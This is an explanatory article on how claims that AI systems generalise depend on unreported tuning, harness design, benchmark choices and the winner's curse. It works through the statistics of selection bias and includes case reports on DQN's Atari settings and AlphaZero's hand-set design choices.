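# How much of an AI generality claim depends on unreported design choices and tuning

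## What a generality claim says, and what it can leave out

In artificial intelligence research, a generality claim is a claim that one system or learning method works across many different tasks, including tasks its developers did not build it for. Researchers usually support it with a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. But people choose the tasks and settings, write the software around the system and decide which results to report, and any of these choices can raise the score without making the system more general.

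Much of the evidence on how far generality claims depend on unreported design choices and tuning comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by acting in an environment, such as a game or simulator, and receiving rewards. Deep RL is RL in which the agent is a neural network. For example, an agent might learn to play two Atari games, Pong and Breakout. In Pong, it moves a paddle to hit a ball past an opponent and earns a point each time the opponent misses. In Breakout, it bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick it breaks. The agent starts with random moves. Over millions of screen frames, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that moves that tended to precede reward become more likely.

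People still have to set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the size of the network, and how much a distant reward counts relative to an immediate one. Settings like these, which people choose before training and the system does not learn, are called hyperparameters. Tuning them means trying several values and keeping the ones that score best. Choosing separate values for Pong and Breakout is per-environment tuning, while using the same values for both gives a single-configuration result. Each run also has a seed, the number that starts its random choices, and changing the seed alone can change the final score.

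Before a language model can play either game, someone has to build a harness for it. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn the screen into text or images the model can take in, determine how much of the past game to keep in view, and pass the model's answer back as a move. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools and adapting to intermediate results, so a harness has a lot to manage.

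### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose developers announce that their agent "masters Pong and Breakout". This could be a trained-system claim, meaning that one trained network plays both games. It could be a single-configuration claim, meaning that one algorithm, with one set of hyperparameters, learned each game in a separate run and produced two networks, neither of which can play the other's game. Or it could be a tunable-method claim, meaning only that the algorithm learned each game once the developers had found good settings for that game. A reader should expect quite different things on a third game, such as Freeway, depending on which claim the developers are making.

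A trained-system claim gives reason to hope that the existing network will do something sensible in Freeway straight away, to the extent that Freeway resembles what the network trained on. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots, describes a generalization benchmark of 44 tasks for a two-armed robot. Twenty are within the training distribution, and the other 24 include variants of those 20 with changed instructions, visuals or required movements. The report's "task generalization" score is based on a harder test of 12 tasks with instructions, objects and starting conditions absent from the training data. A task given to a language model can be new to the user and still closely resemble material from pretraining, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

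A single-configuration claim means that a user can take the published settings, train a new network on a game such as Freeway, and expect a decent result without tuning them. It does not imply that a network trained on Pong can play Freeway. DreamerV3, the RL algorithm in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), is a well-known example. Its developers used the same hyperparameters, including a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00004, on every benchmark, in both 2D and 3D worlds. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same sort of claim for an algorithm called MR.Q, with one set of hyperparameters for 118 environments.

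A generality claim can leave out how the developers arrived at their single configuration. *Flying on Imagination* (2026), a study of drone navigation with a DreamerV3-style model, is unusually open about this. The researchers swept several settings in turn, including the size of the model's internal state (256, 512 or 1,024), carried the best configuration forward each time, and re-ran the overall winner with five seeds. They found the ranking consistent enough across four environments to reuse one configuration in all of them. This result reduces the tuning needed for a fifth environment of the same sort. It is weaker evidence that no tuning is needed at all, because the researchers tuned on those same four environments and judged configurations by the model's prediction loss rather than by successful flights.

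A tunable-method claim is the weakest kind of generality claim. It means that somebody with enough skill, computing time and chances to try again can probably find settings that work for Freeway. This may be the most accurate description of much of RL. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, observes that most, if not all, successful real-world applications of RL have needed a team of experts. But the claim fails on tasks with no simulator and no second attempt, where a newcomer might want to rely on it.

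A trained system can work even if its training method is unreliable. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a blog post on reproducibility in machine learning, imagined a Go-playing system that trains successfully from only one random seed. The trained network would play Go, but the training method would be close to useless to anyone hoping to apply it to another game.

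### Researcher degrees of freedom

The term "researcher degrees of freedom", for the choices behind a result, comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used it in *False-Positive Psychology* for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data: whether to gather more, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. To show how such decisions can produce false findings, they ran an experiment on 20 undergraduates and obtained a statistically significant result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates.

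They then simulated 15,000 experiments in which there was no effect to find. A test at the usual 5% threshold should give a false positive in about 5% of them. Letting the researcher choose between two outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Letting the researcher add ten more observations per group when the first test found no significant effect raised it, alone, to 7.7%. Combining both freedoms with choices about control variables and which conditions to report raised it to 61%. Simmons and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity and the wish for a result, not to malice. They recommended that researchers decide in advance when to stop collecting data, and report that rule along with every condition and variable.

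Running only one analysis does not remove the problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write a test as $T(y;\phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ stands for all the analyst's choices. Fixing $\phi$ in advance avoids the problem, while computing many tests and reporting only the best is fishing. They think the usual case is $T(y;\phi(y))$: the analyst computes a single test, but would have computed a different one had the data looked different. In RL, for example, a developer might watch the agent miss the ball in Breakout, decide that it reacts too slowly, shorten the time for which each action repeats, and run the final experiment once. Had the agent failed in some other way, the developer would have changed something else. Even without fishing, the configuration now carries information about Breakout that will not help in Freeway.

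*The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, compares psychology and machine learning in detail. It argues that researchers in both fields imply that their findings hold beyond the particular data and implementation, while leaving so much of the procedure unstated that others can hardly refute them. Its machine-learning examples come mainly from classification rather than RL. The analogy is also limited because the Beatles effect was zero, whereas an agent that scores well at Breakout really does play Breakout. In AI, the exaggeration is usually in the size of an advantage or how widely it holds.

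An AI project usually starts by choosing its tasks. Atari researchers originally proposed tuning on a small set of games and testing on others, but according to Castro this has become less common, and many papers now tune and test on the same games. Papers also often use only a subset of the available games, and choosing a different subset can reverse the ranking of two algorithms.

Researchers rarely put equal effort into tuning the settings of each model they compare. Jessica Hullman notes that they have a reason to keep adjusting their own model but not the baselines they hope to beat.

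Code details are easier to miss because they look like routine implementation. In games that give the player several lives, such as Breakout, a software option decides whether losing a life ends the training episode. Castro found that this option can change an agent's performance considerably. Among common RL libraries, it is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on by default in CleanRL and StableBaselines3. Two laboratories can therefore both train on Breakout with default settings and still give their agents different problems.

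A language model's score can also depend on its harness, the software that runs around the model. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) verified a harness that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a set of abstract grid puzzles from 31% to 54% without changing the model. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

Scoring the result involves more choices. Atari papers have stopped training after anywhere from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and the ranking of the algorithms can depend on the stopping point. The papers also tend to report scores relative to a human's, using the scores of the game tester employed by the developers of DQN, an early deep RL agent, for a 2015 paper. Finally, an algorithm's developers decide how many random seeds to run and which runs to report.

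Some of these choices go undisclosed. If a paper does not report how many configurations its developers tried, readers cannot work out the number. Other choices are disclosed in an appendix or in the code but are not counted against the headline claim. For example, Breakout awards up to seven points for a brick and Pong awards one point for a rally, so the DQN developers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, and they reported doing so. Castro explains that the clipping also lets one learning rate work across many games. Part of the credit for "one configuration, many games" therefore belongs to people who had looked at how Atari games keep score.

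Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, raised this type of complaint about DeepMind's Go-playing programs. Their developers described superhuman play that started "*tabula rasa*", from a blank slate, which Marcus called overstated. The programs began with the rules of the game and a tree-search procedure. The developers' own papers describe both, so the disclosure that Simmons and colleagues asked for would not resolve this complaint. Researchers still lack an agreed way to subtract the built-in part when they judge how general a program is.

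### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of general ability because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the task (priors) or adding training data (experience). The extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good move for each of an enormous number of game situations and, in a new situation, copies the move from the nearest stored match. Given unlimited training data, such a table could play any video game well but would have almost no ability to handle anything else.

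Chollet's measure of intelligence therefore puts what the developers spent underneath what the system achieved. For each task, in simplified form, the contribution is the expected value of

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

and the measure averages this over a stated range of tasks, with a weight for how much each one matters. Priors have an exact definition:

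$$P=\frac{H(\text{Sol})-H(\text{Sol}\mid \text{IS}_0)}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

Here $H(\text{Sol})$ is the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required level. $H(\text{Sol}\mid \text{IS}_0)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces this solution given the system's starting code. If the starting code is no help, $P$ is 0. If a developer builds a finished Breakout player into the agent, $P$ is close to 1, and the high score counts for little. Nobody can compute these quantities for a real system. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

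It is more useful to distinguish two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations new to the system, while developer-aware generalization counts the developers as part of the system and requires situations new to them as well. In a single-configuration result, each fresh network starts with no experience of its game, but the developers may have spent months watching agents play all of the games. Adding more games does not test developer-aware generalization if the developers know those games too. Chollet objects that large multi-task benchmarks test more skills without testing a different kind of thing. *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of unfamiliar games from the foundation that Chollet co-founded, applies the developer-aware idea to language models by reporting official scores only for systems without special preparation (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

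An obvious objection is that every learner starts with some built-in structure. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, any two search or learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner has to make assumptions to do better than chance on the problems it actually faces. People make many such assumptions. Infants seem to have built-in expectations that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things act towards goals, that small quantities add up, and that space has an inside and an outside. If built-in structure disqualified a learner from being general, people would not count as general either. Marcus goes further and wants AI researchers to pay more attention to innate structure.

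Chollet accepts most of this and calls human priors the source of people's ability to generalize, but replies that a fair test should list the priors it assumes and keep them close to the ones people are born with. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions Chollet's larger theory, granting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that intelligence reduces to it. Readers can account for the priors and data behind a generality claim without settling that dispute.

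Given this objection, the question to ask about built-in structure is how specific it is to the test. For example, a developer might give the Pong and Breakout agent a routine that keeps the paddle under the ball, reward clipping, and an assumption that objects continue to exist as they move. The paddle routine is useless in Freeway. Clipping suits many games with a running score, but it could seriously hurt performance in a task where one outcome matters a thousand times more than another. The assumption about objects is useful almost anywhere. All three may help in Pong and Breakout, so we cannot use scores on those games to judge how specific each one is. Someone has to run the agent on a task the developers had not seen when they made their choices.

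## Theory: how choosing the best result inflates a claim

A configuration's score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck. A developer who tries many configurations and reports the best score selects for both, so the reported score tends to overstate how good the winning configuration is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens even when the developer is honest and all the configurations are equally good.

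### The best of twenty configurations

Suppose a developer tries $k$ configurations of a Breakout agent, all with the same true score $\mu$, meaning the average each would reach over endless reruns. The seed and other chance events add independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The measured score of configuration $i$ is then

$$X_i=\mu+sZ_i$$

where $Z_i$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Since $\mu$ and $s$ are the same for every configuration, the highest score goes to the one with the luckiest draw, and its expected value is

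$$E[\max_i X_i]=\mu+s\,m_k,\qquad m_k=E[\max_i Z_i].$$

To find $m_k$, write $\Phi(x)$ for the chance that one draw falls below $x$. The chance that all $k$ draws do is $\Phi(x)^k$. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, so

$$m_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. For one configuration $m_k$ is zero, and for two it is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. Larger values need a computer. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, list them in a rescaled form, which converts to the following:

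| Configurations tried ($k$) | Expected maximum ($m_k$) | Inflation when $s$ = 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |

If a developer tries 20 configurations that all have a true score of 70, the best one will score about 75.6 on average. The extra 5.6 points are luck, so if someone reruns the winner with a new seed, the expected score is 70, and about two reruns in three will land between 67 and 73. The rerun is in effect a twenty-first draw from the same distribution, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of beating the published score.

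Choosing the best result also distorts comparisons with a baseline. If an older algorithm also has a true score of 70 and the developer runs it once, the new algorithm will seem 5.6 points better. Reporting the best of five configurations of the older algorithm cuts the false gap to 2.1 points, and only equal tuning removes it. Most of the inflation comes from the first few tries, so not knowing whether the developer tried 20 configurations or 50 leaves only 1.1 points of uncertainty.

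In practice some configurations really are better than others. Suppose their true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. On average, the winner's true lead over the typical configuration is then a fraction

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

of its measured lead. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a relation of this form for systems that repeatedly keep the best-scoring change to themselves, and notes that it matches the equation breeders use to predict the response to selection. With $\tau$ and $s$ both equal to 3, the best of 20 configurations leads by 7.9 points on average, of which 4.0 are real. The surviving share of a reported gain, meaning the fraction that remains on a stricter retest, is therefore one half. Equal quality is the worst case, and *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026)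 proves a version of this: real differences between candidates can only reduce the selection bias.

The size of the winner's curse also depends on what the winner's score is compared with. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, compares it separately with the value of the truly best candidate and with the value of the candidate that was selected. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone planning to use the published configuration.

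Testing even a single change can mislead if the developer keeps it only when the score goes up. If a code change truly lowers the score by 3 points and the measurement has noise of 3 points, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is too high by 4.6 points on average, so the developer records a gain of about 1.6 points and keeps a harmful change. Developers may make hundreds of small decisions like this without ever running what they would call a search.

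The remedy that needs the least compute is to rerun the best configuration with new seeds and report only those runs. Averaging five seeds for every configuration also helps, but less. It cuts $s$ from 3 to 1.3 points and the inflation from 5.6 to 2.5.

### The best five of twenty environments

Choosing which environments to report has a similar effect. Suppose a new algorithm is exactly as good as the baseline in each of 20 games, and the measured difference in each game has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer reports the five games with the largest differences. The five highest of 20 standard normal draws have an expected mean of 1.21, so the reported gain will be about 3.6 points on average.

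A reader who thinks the five games are the whole experiment would calculate a standard error of $3/\sqrt5$, or 1.3 points. The gain would then look 2.7 standard errors from zero and pass the usual significance test. Rerunning the same five games or reporting all 20 would bring the expected gain back to zero.

If we change one assumption and let the algorithm's real advantage vary between games, with a standard deviation of 3 points around an average of zero, the five best measured differences will average about 5.2 points. When those five games are rerun, the expected average falls to about 2.6 points, which remains above zero because the algorithm really is better at them. On five new games of the same kind, the expected gain is zero.

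A rerun removes the effect of luck on a score, but not the effect of real fit to the tested environments. This also applies to hyperparameters. If a developer finds the action-repeat setting that suits Breakout, the Breakout score will replicate with new seeds, even though the setting may be poor for Freeway. A generality claim is about other environments, so replication on the original ones cannot settle it.

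### Sampling the environments

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) named this second problem and proposed a remedy in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They define evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation but not in the target distribution, the range of conditions the evaluation is supposed to represent. The familiar kind is data overfitting, where a trained model fits chance features of one data set. An RL agent can usually get fresh data from its simulator, so they worry more about environment overfitting, where the learning algorithm itself is tailored too closely to one environment.

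The simulator protects against the first problem but makes the second worse, because a designer can try any number of learning rates and ways of representing the game, and each try reveals more about the eventual test. The paper's extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Researchers already know the best policy, so an "algorithm" that follows it from the first step will beat every algorithm that has to learn.

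However, specialization is not always a fault. Whiteson and colleagues call it fitting when a designer customizes an algorithm to the target distribution, and overfitting when the designer customizes it to the test in a way that worsens performance on the target distribution. Tuning an algorithm so that it works only on helicopters is therefore fine if the claim is about helicopters, but can be overfitting if the claim is broader.

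Whiteson and colleagues propose replacing the single test environment with a distribution over environments. In the open version, the designer knows the distribution and may tune on any number of samples from it, but the evaluator then tests the agent on newly drawn environments. In the secret version, the designer sees only a fixed set of tuning environments and never learns the distribution. Secrecy guards against a distribution that only approximates the real target, but it requires a trusted third party, so Whiteson and colleagues think this version suits competitions better than comparisons over many years.

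Whiteson and colleagues tried the open version on families of environments built from three classic tasks: Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. The environments differed in their level of random disturbance, in how they distorted the agent's observations, and in whether starting positions were fixed or random. To test whether it helps an agent to work out the range of its observations as it goes, they compared this adaptive agent with one that used a single range wide enough for every environment, and with a "cheater" that knew the right range each time.

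For each type of agent, the researchers ran 3,024 configurations once on each of 25 tuning environments and kept the one with the best average. They then ran each winner on 100 additional test environments. Each winner was probably quite lucky on the tuning environments, but that luck does not carry over to the test scores. The adaptive agent significantly outperformed the fixed-range agent on all three families and roughly matched the cheater. A test on one environment could not have shown the benefit of adapting, because a designer could have looked up the right range for that environment.

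Whiteson and colleagues say that they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive agent. Sampling makes the choice of distribution visible, but people can still choose a convenient one. Sampling is also hard to apply to a benchmark like Atari, a fixed list of games that people wrote by hand, because there is no known distribution from which to draw new games.

The choice of configuration also depends on how scores are combined. Across all three families pooled together, the adaptive configuration with the highest average score was significantly worse than one chosen by pairwise votes when the two were compared head-to-head. Reward scales are arbitrary, so an environment with large rewards can dominate an average.

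### Two searches, opposite conclusions

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of configurations, but researchers choose which hyperparameter values to search. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that this choice can change which method appears better.

Their example compares optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights during training. They trained the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. They first repeated an earlier study's search, which tuned the learning rate and left the other settings of the popular optimizer Adam at their defaults. Adam performed worse than two simpler optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a variant called heavy ball. When they also tuned $\epsilon$, a constant in the denominator of Adam's update, all the optimizers performed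 about equally well.

Confidence intervals did not reveal the problem because they measure how much results vary between runs of the same search, not how much they would vary under a different one. Cooper and colleagues add that nobody draws search ranges from a known probability distribution, so ordinary statistics has no basis for estimating the variation between searches.

The claim should specify which version of Adam it covers, because Adam with a very large $\epsilon$ behaves much like SGD with momentum. One could object that the second search was therefore too generous, since it partly allowed Adam to behave like the optimizers it was compared with. But the first search did not establish which version the claim covers either.

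To define a safe procedure, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to mislead the reader. It can run searches with any permitted ranges and seeds, and delete the records of any it dislikes, but it has a limited computing budget $t$. A procedure for drawing conclusions is defended against this demon if there is no claim $p$ for which the demon could, within the budget, reliably get the reader to conclude $p$ and could also have got the reader to conclude "not $p$". In their notation, with $\Diamond_t$ for "the demon can bring about within budget $t$" and $B$ for "the reader concludes", the requirement is

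$$\neg(\Diamond_t Bp\;\wedge\;\Diamond_t B\neg p).$$

The definition needs a budget because, with unlimited computing time, the demon could rerun a search until chance produced whatever result it wanted. The definition therefore protects only up to a stated amount of effort, and a larger budget is a stricter standard.

One way to meet it is to run $K\times R$ random trials, split them into $R$ groups of $K$, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this works if

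$$R\ge\sqrt{t\,e^{\gamma K}/K}$$

where $\gamma$ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ. For fixed $K$ and $\gamma$, the honest researcher has the advantage: a demon with four times the budget requires only twice as many groups. The catch is $\gamma$. If one permitted search fixes $\epsilon$ and another varies it over a continuous range, $\gamma$ is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Researchers have to agree roughly where to search before it can protect them.

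Cooper and colleagues also tested a looser version, with 200 random trials per optimizer. They drew 11 records at a time, took a majority vote, and repeated this 10,000 times. About 79% of the votes went against the claim that SGD outperforms Adam. A reader who requires 75% agreement would reject the claim, but one who requires 80% would conclude nothing. The method can only prevent contradictory conclusions within the budget, and Cooper and colleagues do not promise that a defended conclusion is true.

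### Correcting the winner's curse

Language-model developers face the same problem when they try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN. It starts once the search for prompts has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidate prompts, and take a pool of questions that the search did not use.
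2. Split the pool at random into two halves. Use the first half to give each candidate a weight that rises with its score.
3. Score the candidates on the second half, and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions many times, without rerunning the search.

Each split uses one half of the questions to set the weights and the other half to compute the reported score, so a candidate's luck on the first half doesn't inflate that score. The mathematical guarantee assumes a fixed shortlist, a large pool of independent questions from the same source, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Smoothness matters when two candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation, intervals meant to contain the right value 95% of the time did so as little as 89.8% of the time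 when the method picked only the top scorer, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

One simulation isolates the winner's curse by giving every candidate the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and testing them on 500 questions. Choosing the best candidate and reporting its score on the same questions overstated accuracy by 1.5 points with three candidates, 3.7 with 20 and 4.0 with 50. SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.3 points of the true accuracy throughout. When one system had 50 candidates and an equally good rival had three, the system with more candidates appeared better 94% of the time.

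Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The best score on the shortlist exceeded their reference value by between 1.0 and 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. These results need careful reading because the reference value assumes that the user deploys a weighted mixture of the candidates, as SIREN does. With the weights in these experiments, a prompt that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist.

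Someone who deploys the top prompt should expect to do better than that average. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with performance on fresh data under that method's own deployment rule, the simple maximum was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Most of the headline gap therefore seems to come from the choice of what to deploy, and the winner's curse on these shortlists was small.

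SIREN also treats the finished search as fixed, so it cannot estimate how well a second search would have done. Its fresh questions come from the same benchmark, so it corrects for luck with particular questions but not for fit to the benchmark as a whole.

### Why the effect is often smaller than the formula suggests

We cannot calculate the size of the effect in practice from theory alone, because a typical paper omits numbers the formula requires. Developers rarely say how many configurations they tried, and there is often no definite count because of Gelman and Loken's forking paths. The effects of hyperparameters therefore have to be measured in tuning experiments. Still, there are two general reasons to expect less inflation than we would get by calculating $s\,m_k$ with a casual guess for $s$.

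The standard error $s$ shrinks as the test set grows. For a model with 70% true accuracy, it is 4.6 points on 100 questions and 0.46 points on 10,000. For the best of 20 equally good candidates, the inflation falls from 8.6 points to 0.9. This may partly explain why retests with new questions have found that reusing a test set often does limited harm.

Correlation between candidates helps as well. If all the candidates answer the same questions, an easy batch raises every score together and gives none of them an edge. When the noise in every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the inflation becomes

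$$s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k.$$

A correlation of 0.75 between candidates halves the inflation, from 5.6 points to 2.8 in the first example. For the 20 candidates in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the simple formula gives 4.1 points, slightly more than the 3.7 they found with shared questions.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured the benefit of shared questions using real answers. They ran one small language model in eight configurations, varying the randomness of its output, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether it reasoned step by step. When all eight answered the same 64 MMLU-Pro questions, the best score overstated the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points. When each answered its own eight questions, for the same total of 64, the overstatement rose to 18.9 points. Much of the difference comes from scoring each configuration on eight questions instead of 64,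 and the rest comes mainly from losing the correlation between the configurations' scores.

They also derived the tightest worst-case limits on this inflation that hold for any shape of noise. For the shared questions, the limit was 14.9 points, nearly five times the actual inflation. Such a limit can rule out a very large winner's curse, but it is a poor estimate of the curse's usual size.

Neither reason is very reassuring in deep RL, where much of the noise comes from training. Viakhirev and colleagues scored each candidate once, retrained none of them and resampled only the test questions, so their figures exclude training noise. Testing a trained Breakout agent on 10,000 games instead of 100 measures that agent more precisely, but only training more agents can show whether another seed would have produced a worse one.

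## Case reports: what people set by hand in four systems presented as general

Papers seldom report how many configurations their developers tried, but the papers and their appendices reveal many of the things people set by hand. The four systems here all come from DeepMind, now Google DeepMind: DQN (2015), AlphaZero (2017), DreamerV3 (2023) and a learning rule that a computer discovered (2025). The developers presented each system as general, but they differed in what they kept fixed across tasks, what they changed, where they tuned and how much of this they disclosed.

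### DQN: 49 Atari games

DQN (deep Q-network) learns Atari games from the screen and the score. Its neural network takes in four recent screen images and estimates how much reward will follow each joystick action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Its developers claimed that it played at a level comparable to a professional games tester's across 49 games, using the same algorithm, network architecture and hyperparameters. This is a single-configuration claim, since they trained a new network for each game. Only the number of outputs changed, because the games offer between 4 and 18 actions.

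DQN's developers chose its hyperparameters on five games: Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider. They called the search informal and said a systematic one would have taken too much computing time. They did not report how many settings they tried. But the search did not directly use the other 44 games, so lucky scores during tuning could not have inflated the results on those games. DQN's success on many of them is good evidence that its settings carry over from one Atari game to another.

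The comparison with people involved further choices. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for the normalized score:

$$100\times\frac{\text{DQN score}-\text{random score}}{\text{human score}-\text{random score}}$$

In Breakout, random play scores about 2 points and the tester scored about 30, so every 28 points add another 100% to the normalized score. A few games like this could dominate an average. The developers instead counted the games in which DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's level, and found 29 of 49. They chose the 75% threshold themselves, and the count doesn't show how badly DQN did in the other 20 games. In one of them, Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to explore for a long time before scoring, DQN did no better than random play.

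Three more choices changed the problem that the agent had to solve. One was frame skipping, in which DQN chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between. This saves computation and also reduces the number of decisions the agent makes before a reward arrives. DQN multiplied the value of a reward by 0.99 for each of those decisions. A reward 400 frames away therefore kept 37% of its value with frame skipping, but would have kept only 2% if the agent had made a decision on every frame.

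Two versions of DQN show how a setting for one game can turn into a general rule. In 2013, its developers skipped four frames in every game except Space Invaders, where they skipped three because skipping four made the blinking lasers invisible to the agent. In 2015, they skipped four in every game and merged each frame with the one before it, so that blinking objects stayed visible. They could drop the exception from the list of settings only because people had watched the agent play Space Invaders and worked out what it was missing.

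Reward clipping also changed the agent's goal. It made every brick in Breakout count the same, so DQN learned to maximize how often it scored rather than its total score.

Finally, the developers used the game's life counter to mark the end of a training episode, so the agent learned as if losing a life meant losing all future reward, although the game continued. This probably helps in games that are mostly about survival, but could mislead an agent in a game where giving up a life is worthwhile. Researchers later changed several of these Atari conventions.

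The developers disclosed all three choices but did not report how the 49 scores would change without them. They did test experience replay, in which the agent stores its experience and trains on random samples of it. According to Google Research, performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched it off.

### AlphaZero: chess, shogi and Go

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, "given no domain knowledge except the game rules". AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that some forecasters took as a sign of how much simple learning methods could achieve.

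AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, in a cycle:

1. A neural network takes in the position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win.
2. A tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, with 800 simulations per move during training. It favours moves that look strong or that it has rarely tried.
3. The program picks a move according to how often the search visited it, and plays on to the end of the game.
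4. Training adjusts the network so that its move estimates come closer to the search's choices and its prediction of the winner comes closer to the actual result.

The developers trained a separate network for each game, with the same network architecture and almost the same hyperparameters. The main differences were in how they represented the games and in the noise that made the program try unfamiliar moves:

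| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input planes | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves in the output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Noise setting ($\alpha$) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

An input plane is a grid that records one kind of fact about the position, such as where a player's pawns stand. For chess, the developers added planes for castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress, since the rules depend on all of these. They encoded a chess move by its starting square, direction and distance. When they used a plain list of moves instead, in chess and shogi, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical, so this piece of human design contributed little.

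The noise setting, $\alpha$, was the only hyperparameter that Silver and colleagues described as an exception to their rule against game-specific tuning. They made $\alpha$ smaller for games with more legal moves, which concentrates the noise on fewer moves. This exception weakens the generality claim only slightly, because the formula needs just a rough count of legal moves and a user could apply it to a fourth game without a hyperparameter search.

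Most of the tuning had been done earlier, on Go. The developers of AlphaGo Zero had used Bayesian optimization, an automated search that learns from its previous trials, to set a hyperparameter of the tree search. AlphaZero kept that value for Go, chess and shogi. Chess and shogi were therefore a real test of settings chosen for Go, whose rules suit the network better. Silver and colleagues did not say how many attempts at chess and shogi came before the runs they reported. They wrote that training worked for "many reasonable choices" of representation, but described only a few.

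Marcus based his objection to the words "*tabula rasa*" on a framework in which an agent's cognition is a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition}=f(a,r,k,e)$$

Here $a$ is the built-in algorithms, $r$ is the built-in ways of representing things, $k$ is the built-in knowledge and $e$ is experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and almost no $a$. People supplied DeepMind's Go programs with the tree search, the rules, the board representation and convolutional layers, a network design that can recognize the same pattern anywhere on the board. Most of the 17 people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper knew Go well, and one had been European champion.

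Marcus compared the newer programs with DQN, which came closer to a blank slate because it received no rules, no tree search, and no game-specific representation beyond the screen, score and joystick actions. He argued that if DQN could not learn to play Go at the highest level, some of the newer programs' strength must come from their extra structure. He suspected that DeepMind had tried DQN on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence. Even if DQN did fail at Go, we could not tell how much of the difference came from built-in structure, because AlphaZero also learned from self-play and used thousands of specialized chips.

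One item on Marcus's list mattered less than he suggested. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, and Marcus counted the decision to leave this out for chess as another use of human knowledge. But the developers also left it out of AlphaZero's version of Go, and AlphaZero still beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The match shows that a very strong Go program can do without symmetry, but it does not show that symmetry is useless, because this AlphaGo Zero had trained for only three days.

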